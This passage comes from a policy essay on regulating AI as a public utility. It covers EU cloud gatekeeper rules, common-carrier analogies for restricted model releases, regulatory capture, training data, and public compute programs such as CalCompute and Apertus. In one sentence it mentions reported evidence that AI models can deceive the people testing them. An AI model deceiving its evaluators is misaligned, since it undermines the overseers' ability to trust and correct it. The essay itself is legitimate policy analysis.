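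The United States appears to have no federal law that separates cloud businesses from AI model businesses or gives AI companies a general duty to serve. From 2021 onwards, Congress considered several bills to restrict large platforms, including the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, but it had passed none of them by September 2025, when Ramzanali published his draft.

The European Union went further on December 8, 2026, when it placed Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. The DMA sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their users. Amazon said it would appeal, and Microsoft complained that the EU had left out Google, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026).

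The grounds for the decision are close to Rahman's idea of vulnerability. The DMA normally presumes that a service is a gatekeeper if it meets numerical tests, including having 45 million monthly users in the EU. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported in June that neither cloud met these tests. De Streel explains that the Commission can also consider qualitative signs of dependence, such as whether users are locked in, and had already done so for Apple's iPad software. He considers the DMA an emerging form of utility regulation, although its drafters did not conceive of it as one.

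The DMA may still do little for the startup waiting for chips. It forbids gatekeepers to use their business customers' private data to compete with those customers, which should discourage copying. But its ban on self-preferencing concerns rankings, and its requirement to offer fair access terms covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. Neither clearly applies to a cloud company that gives its own AI lab the next batch of chips. Partly for this reason, Von Thun and Colville want the EU to amend the DMA and to impose a formal duty of fair access on cloud companies. The DMA's list of regulated services includes virtual assistants but not foundation models. A separate EU law, the Data Act, has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025 and, as enacted, bans switching charges from January 2027.

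### When a model is too dangerous to offer to everyone

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because it was unusually good at hacking. A simple duty to serve all comers would forbid this, but Ramzanali's rule protects only "lawful and reasonable use", and Narechania and Sitaraman allow limited exceptions to open access.

Courts and regulators have long faced a version of this problem with common carriers, the businesses that transport goods for the public. At common law, a carrier had to accept the kinds of goods it offered to carry but could refuse others. In the *Nitro-Glycerine Case* of 1872, which arose after a leaking package blew up in Wells Fargo's San Francisco office, the Supreme Court said that a carrier could insist on knowing what was in a package if it had good reason to think the contents were dangerous. Regulators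 later wrote detailed standards for packing and labeling dangerous goods, and carriers lost some of their freedom to refuse them. In 1979, a federal appeals court held that railroads had to carry radioactive materials that met the federal safety standards, even though the railroads did not want the business.

On this precedent, equal-access law could permit a restricted release but have a regulator set the conditions, whereas Anthropic chose the recipients itself. The regulator could publish requirements, such as verified identity, secure systems and a legitimate defensive purpose, and Anthropic would have to serve every organization that met them. A small hospital network would then have the same claim to access as a large bank. This would answer Rahman's worry about arbitrary power without releasing the model to everyone. The analogy is imperfect because railroads carry chlorine that other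 companies make, while Anthropic makes the dangerous product itself. Regulators would also need to write standards quickly, since Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, only two months later, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Some writers make safety the main reason for treating AI as a utility. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* begins with OpenAI's warning in April 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and with evidence that models can deceive the people testing them. Sitaraman and Narechania make the argument most fully in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Governments license airlines and nuclear plants partly to keep them safe, and could license certain foundation models for the same reason. They could also require cloud companies to check who their customers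 are, as banks do, and require applications to register with the model or cloud they use, so that investigators could trace dangerous applications.

This is a good argument for licensing, but danger alone doesn't justify regulating prices or guaranteeing access. Drug regulators approve medicines without requiring manufacturers to sell to everyone. Licensing connects to utility law because it can limit competition. If the government keeps most companies out for safety's sake, the public has a stronger claim to fair treatment from the few it admits.

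### Whether regulation protects the companies it regulates

Adam Thierer's objection to Rahman is also strongest when applied to licensing. In Boston Review, Thierer argued that utility regulation had repeatedly discouraged new competitors, investment and innovation, and that the regulated industries had often captured it for their own benefit. His main evidence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines until the Carter administration abolished it. The board let established airlines run the industry as a cartel, closed off routes to newcomers and drove up fares. Thierer points out that many of the reformers were on the left, including Edward Kennedy, Ralph Nader and Alfred Kahn, the economist Carter chose to oversee the change. He adds that deregulating industries such as trucking, telecommunications and natural gas saved consumers billions of dollars. He also notes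 that AOL, MySpace and BlackBerry once looked unassailable, and that utility rules might have kept them alive.

Rahman conceded much of this in his reply. He agreed that the New Deal's regulatory agencies were prone to capture and relied too heavily on insulated experts. He defended what he called the utility "ethos", a concern with private power and public accountability, and treated the traditional utility as only one way of acting on it. Cooperatives, labor standards and rules that help competitors enter could serve the same end. His position is coherent, but he argues for it from history and principle and offers no evidence that more democratic agencies would resist capture better. He also concedes some points that a defender of regulated prices would need to contest.

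Narechania and Sitaraman answer the part of the objection about innovation. A company that controls an essential input can copy its customers' products or undercut them, and investors who expect this will not fund newcomers. Economists have modeled such "kill zones" around dominant platforms. Their historical example is the internet, where nondiscrimination and separation rules kept the companies that carried data from controlling online applications, and applications flourished. The example is strong, but cheaper computers and abundant investment also helped, and it is hard to say how much of the growth the rules caused.

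Much of the disagreement comes from treating utility regulation as a single thing. The airline board set fares and decided who could fly where, so its record is a serious reason for caution about licensing AI developers or fixing the price of a chip-hour. It is much weaker evidence against separation or interoperability, which are meant to let new companies in. Thierer's examples of dominant companies that later declined, such as MySpace, also suit some layers better than others. They don't fit the cloud market well, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all entered it by 2010 and still dominate it.

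Neither side has evidence from a regulated cloud market, because until now there has hardly been one. The EU's decision may begin to provide some. It covers Amazon and Microsoft but not Google, so researchers will be able to see whether those two companies invest less than Google and whether their customers find it easier to leave.

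## Publicly owned computing power and models

A regulator could make a cloud company rent chips to every AI lab on equal terms and still have no say over what the labs do with them. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Georgetown law professor Julie Cohen treats this as a serious weakness in the public utility approach. She discusses Rahman as well as Narechania and Sitaraman, and supports their aim of opening up access to data centers and chips, but doubts that wider access will do much about the quality of what the labs build.

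### What utility regulation leaves to companies

Cohen finds that people use "public utility" in three senses. Some mean a kind of resource, such as a natural monopoly or an essential service that customers use more or less continuously. Others mean a kind of regulation, which in the twentieth century consisted largely of price controls and duties to serve. Still others mean the whole arrangement by which a government gets private companies to provide infrastructure, mainly by giving them the right incentives. People who agree that AI is a public utility can therefore want quite different laws.

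She argues that in all three senses, companies still decide how to design the infrastructure and what inputs to use. An electricity grid is a natural monopoly whether its power comes from coal or wind, and a city can take its water from a river, an aquifer or a watershed hundreds of miles away. Regulators made sure that customers got power and water on fair terms, but mostly let the companies choose the sources. When climate change and water shortages made the sources matter more, companies that had done well under the old rules were among the loudest opponents of new ones. Much of the regulation of sources had to come from environmental law instead. The Clean Air Act, for example, limits a power plant's emissions regardless of how fairly its owner treats customers.

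Among the inputs to AI, training data concerns Cohen most. Narechania and Sitaraman place data inside the model layer, but she calls it a category error to treat datasets as just part of building models. Large datasets already support targeted advertising, personalized feeds and many other businesses. Decisions about what a dataset includes and how to label and link it affect everything built on it later. A developer that replaces its model but keeps its dataset will reproduce many of the same patterns.

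Much of this data comes from platforms designed to hold people's attention. It includes posts written to be shared widely, paid promotion, and a growing amount of AI-generated text. Cohen blames these origins for generative AI's invented facts and antisocial output. Her explanation is more convincing for the antisocial output. A model trained only on encyclopedias would still make things up, because it would still be predicting plausible text, and she accepts that some of this risk will always remain. She doesn't settle the empirical question of how much better a model would be without the material written to attract attention.

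Cohen thinks Rahman and Teachout's proposed ban on targeted advertising is a good idea but wouldn't solve this problem. The ban would stop companies from using behavioral data to target ads, but not from collecting it, and would affect AI training only indirectly, by changing the advertising material that models learn from. Rahman and Teachout (2020), in *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, expected the ban to remove the incentive to harvest data. That was a fair assumption when advertising was the main use for the data. Cohen is right on this point, because a company funded by subscriptions may now still want every post and click to train its next model. The 2020 essay also mentions a tax on data mining, which could reach collection for any purpose. But a tax would make data more expensive without improving it, and companies would keep the data they already had.

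Cohen's argument works less well as a criticism of Rahman's whole framework, because he also wants public options, and the owner of a service can choose its inputs. *Written testimony of K. Sabeel Rahman* (2020), given to a House antitrust subcommittee, names Amazon's cloud service as part of the infrastructure of information. It also mentions proposals for a public credit registry to replace private bureaus such as Experian, whose scores Rahman considers discriminatory. A credit registry is a dataset, so these proposals are close to what Cohen wants for AI.

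Rahman describes public options mostly in terms of access, as "plain vanilla" services with fair prices and no discrimination. A public service can meet that description and still be badly designed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, became one of the country's largest burners of coal.

Cohen's own remedies combine regulation with public provision. Developers would have to disclose where their data came from. Regulators would ban three kinds of data from training, much as they ban chemicals that are dangerous in any amount: data about what engages people, data derived from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake activity. She also wants research into publicly maintained datasets, with libraries as a possible example. The bans would be hard to enforce because so much of the open web was written to attract attention. But a public developer could adopt them voluntarily and show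 whether they work.

### The case for a public option

Narechania and Sitaraman want a public option mainly in cloud computing. It would compete with private clouds, add a supplier that could keep working when another failed, and give researchers affordable computing power for projects that companies have no reason to fund. They point to Japan, whose government was building a supercomputer to offer cloud services to AI companies.

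Narechania and Sitaraman argue that competition should also improve the public service. They cite a 1977 study of Minneapolis, where the city's garbage collectors became more productive after private collectors began competing with them. But the case for a public cloud depends more on a public competitor improving private companies, which the study doesn't show.

In *How to build AI for democracy*, an excerpt from their 2025 book, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that governments build AI models and offer them free or at cost. A public developer has no shareholders to satisfy, and private companies would have to compete with its openness as well as its price. They also think that democratic governments should not use secret, proprietary systems to make civic decisions. This proposal comes closer to answering Cohen, because the public would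 have some say over what the developer built and what data it used. However, it relies on officials responding to voters about technical choices that few voters follow.

A state that owns its chips can decide who uses them and on what terms, which fits Rahman's framework as long as the state treats users fairly. A public model with published weights fits even better, since anyone can run it and the government can't take it back. A government subscription to a private service doesn't fit, because its users still depend on the company that sells it.

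California is pursuing all of these at once. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that the state announced a contract in June 2026 that gives its agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reported that the University of California announced another deal in November, to give students ChatGPT, while considering its own data centers. The state's community colleges were asking for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which they said would cost a fraction as much as commercial products. The Claude discount shows that a large customer can negotiate a lower price, but the state will have to negotiate again when the contract ends.

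### Four public programs

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is an American program that gives researchers computing power, data and models. The National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since January 2024. Empire AI is a consortium of New York universities with a shared computing center in Buffalo. CalCompute is California's plan for a public cloud. Apertus is a language model that Swiss public universities trained on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano.

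| | NAIRR pilot | Empire AI | CalCompute | Apertus and Alps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | A 2023 plan for the full program asked for $2.6 billion over six years | $400 million at launch, from the state, universities and donors | None yet | About 100 million Swiss francs for Alps |
| Chips | Equivalent to about 5,000 H100s at launch | 288 Nvidia Blackwell chips in its second system | None | 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, with up to 4,096 used for Apertus |
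| Owner | Government laboratories, universities and companies own separate parts | A nonprofit consortium | The University of California, if possible | ETH Zurich owns Alps |
| Users | American researchers and educators | Researchers at member institutions | Researchers, startups and public-interest groups, as planned | Researchers use Alps; anyone can use Apertus |
| Suppliers | Several, including Nvidia and Microsoft | Nvidia | None chosen | HPE built Alps with Nvidia chips |
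| Status | Pilot; the foundation sought an operator for a permanent version in 2025 | Operating and expanding in stages | Unfunded in December 2026 | Available since September 2025 |

NAIRR mixes public computers with private services. When the pilot began, Nvidia promised it $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Before Congress decided on a permanent program, Narechania and Sitaraman had warned that if NAIRR mostly bought time from the big cloud companies, it would strengthen the companies it was supposed to compete with. Researchers would still get computing power they could not otherwise afford, but public money would pay for them to learn Microsoft's tools.

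CalCompute would be much closer to a true public option, since California's 2025 law *SB 53* calls for a cloud platform that the state fully owns and hosts. Economic Security Project, which supported the law, said the plan would "dilute this concentrated market". CalCompute has produced no computing power so far. Under the law, the plan takes effect only when the state funds it, and the governor's May 2026 budget revision did not include the money. An independent group then formed the planning consortium itself, with the responsible agency's approval, and an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund sought donations to pay for the required report. The report, due on January 1, 2027, must estimate CalCompute's cost and recommend who should govern it.

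Apertus is the best example of public control over a model's design. Its developers published the training data and methods, respected websites' requests not to be used for AI training, and included more than 1,000 languages, among them Swiss German and Romansh. A company seeking the largest market would have little reason to spend much on Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. Public ownership made the data easier to inspect and its collection somewhat more respectful of the data's owners, but most of the training text still came from the open web.

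### Whether public programs are large enough to matter

All of these programs are far smaller than the largest private ones. By mid-2025, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had about 200,000 chips of the same generation as those in Alps, almost 19 times as many, and companies have built larger clusters since. Empire AI's 288 chips are newer, but even if each did three times the work of a Colossus chip, Colossus would have more than 200 times the capacity. If a cluster of 200,000 chips costs $10 billion, as in the earlier example, Empire AI's $400 million would buy 8,000 chips, with nothing left for operating costs. The €7 billion that the European Union set aside for its supercomputers from 2021 to 2027 would also buy less than one such cluster.

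ITIF's *Broadband Myths* (2021), from a think tank skeptical of municipal networks, made the same objection to public broadband. American broadband companies spent an average of more than $74 billion a year in the 2010s, far more than city governments could match. Yet Guttentag's *A Light in Digital Darkness* (2018) describes Chattanooga's public network as faster and more affordable than almost any other in the world. Chattanooga only had to outdo the companies serving one city, whereas a public cluster in Buffalo would compete with the entire national market, because a lab can rent chips from another state. During a shortage, private clouds could lose a few hundred customers to the public cluster and still rent out every chip they had.

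So the objection is right about today's programs, at least on price. A small cluster could still serve as a yardstick by publishing what a chip-hour costs to provide and how long the chips remain useful. Those figures would help a regulator set private prices. The comparison would have to adjust for the government's cheaper borrowing and lower taxes. Private power companies complained for years that these advantages made the Tennessee Valley Authority's rates an unfair standard. But NAIRR and Empire AI allocate computing time to eligible researchers and do not sell it to the general public, so neither offers ordinary customers a price to compare. In that respect, they are closer to research grants than to Rahman's public option.

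Size also matters less for safety testing, because most tests of a model need far fewer chips than training it did. In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended building CalCompute partly so that independent researchers could test advanced AI systems, StateScoop reported. The agency suggested paying for it with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay outside organizations to verify their safety. A researcher testing an OpenAI model has good reason not to depend on Microsoft for computing power.

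A public model can have more influence for its cost because copying it costs almost nothing. But private developers already release strong models for free, so Switzerland's Apertus adds little to the pressure on prices. It would become much more valuable if they stopped, because a government can require a public developer to keep publishing. To be a real alternative then, it would have to stay within perhaps a year of the best private models, and Switzerland probably lacks the resources for that.

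### Dependence, obsolescence and political control

Public clusters such as Empire AI and Alps also run on Nvidia's hardware, so they offer an alternative to Amazon's cloud but not to Nvidia, the dominant chip company. Owning the chips still reduces dependence on Nvidia, because it can't raise the price of a chip it has already sold, while a cloud company can change its terms when a contract ends. A government can also choose another supplier, as the US Department of Energy did when it used AMD chips in its Frontier supercomputer. This takes more programming, but it gives developers a reason to write software that works without Nvidia.

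Cohen also worries that if governments expand access to compute without considering chip design, they may deepen the industry's dependence on a design that only a few companies can afford. Some chips are designed for huge centralized clusters with enormous supplies of energy, and others aren't. She would use federal grants to encourage training methods that need less data and computing power. Such methods would also suit a public developer with a small budget.

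Public hardware goes out of date as fast as private hardware, and governments are often better at paying for a new facility than at maintaining one. Buying in stages, as Empire AI has done, keeps the whole system from becoming obsolete at once. Many researchers can manage with older chips, and the rise in H100 rental prices suggests that commercial customers can too. A public cluster can be useful without the newest hardware, but it needs a regular budget, which CalCompute's supporters have not yet secured.

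Political control is a more basic objection. A government that owns a model could make it favor official views, and a government that owns a cluster could deny its critics computing time. Schneier and Sanders accept that a public model might be nationalistic, that Americans are unlikely to trust one from China, and that some people won't trust their own government's model either. They reply that voters have more control over a democratic government than customers have over a company, especially where competition is weak. This is true in general, but elections held every few years are a slow way to correct a biased chatbot, and a minority may lose every election.

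Rahman's work on Flint supports the objection, since he argues that people can be vulnerable to a public provider as well as a private one. The best safeguards limit what the government can do with its ownership. Published weights let users keep the earlier version of a model after officials change it, and published rules for allocating chips make it easier to prove that an agency punished a critic. Having several public owners also helps, because a researcher turned away by one program might find a place in another. The universities in Empire AI and those in Switzerland are also at some distance from ministers.

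Cooperatives would give control to users. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government own together, or a model whose users govern it and earn a stake by contributing data. They draw on early American corporations, many of which ran canals, turnpikes and banks as legal monopolies. Legislatures restricted the voting rights of large shareholders in these companies, which gave more power to the people who used the service and made overcharging less likely. A cooperative returns its profits to its members, so it has little to gain from overcharging them and may not need a regulator to set its prices. Empire AI already resembles a cooperative, since the institutions that use its computers help to run it. Cooperatives would have difficulty raising money, because a group of startups or small colleges can't pay for a large cluster in advance. Rural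 Americans faced the same problem with electricity in the 1930s, and the federal government gave their cooperatives cheap loans to build the lines.
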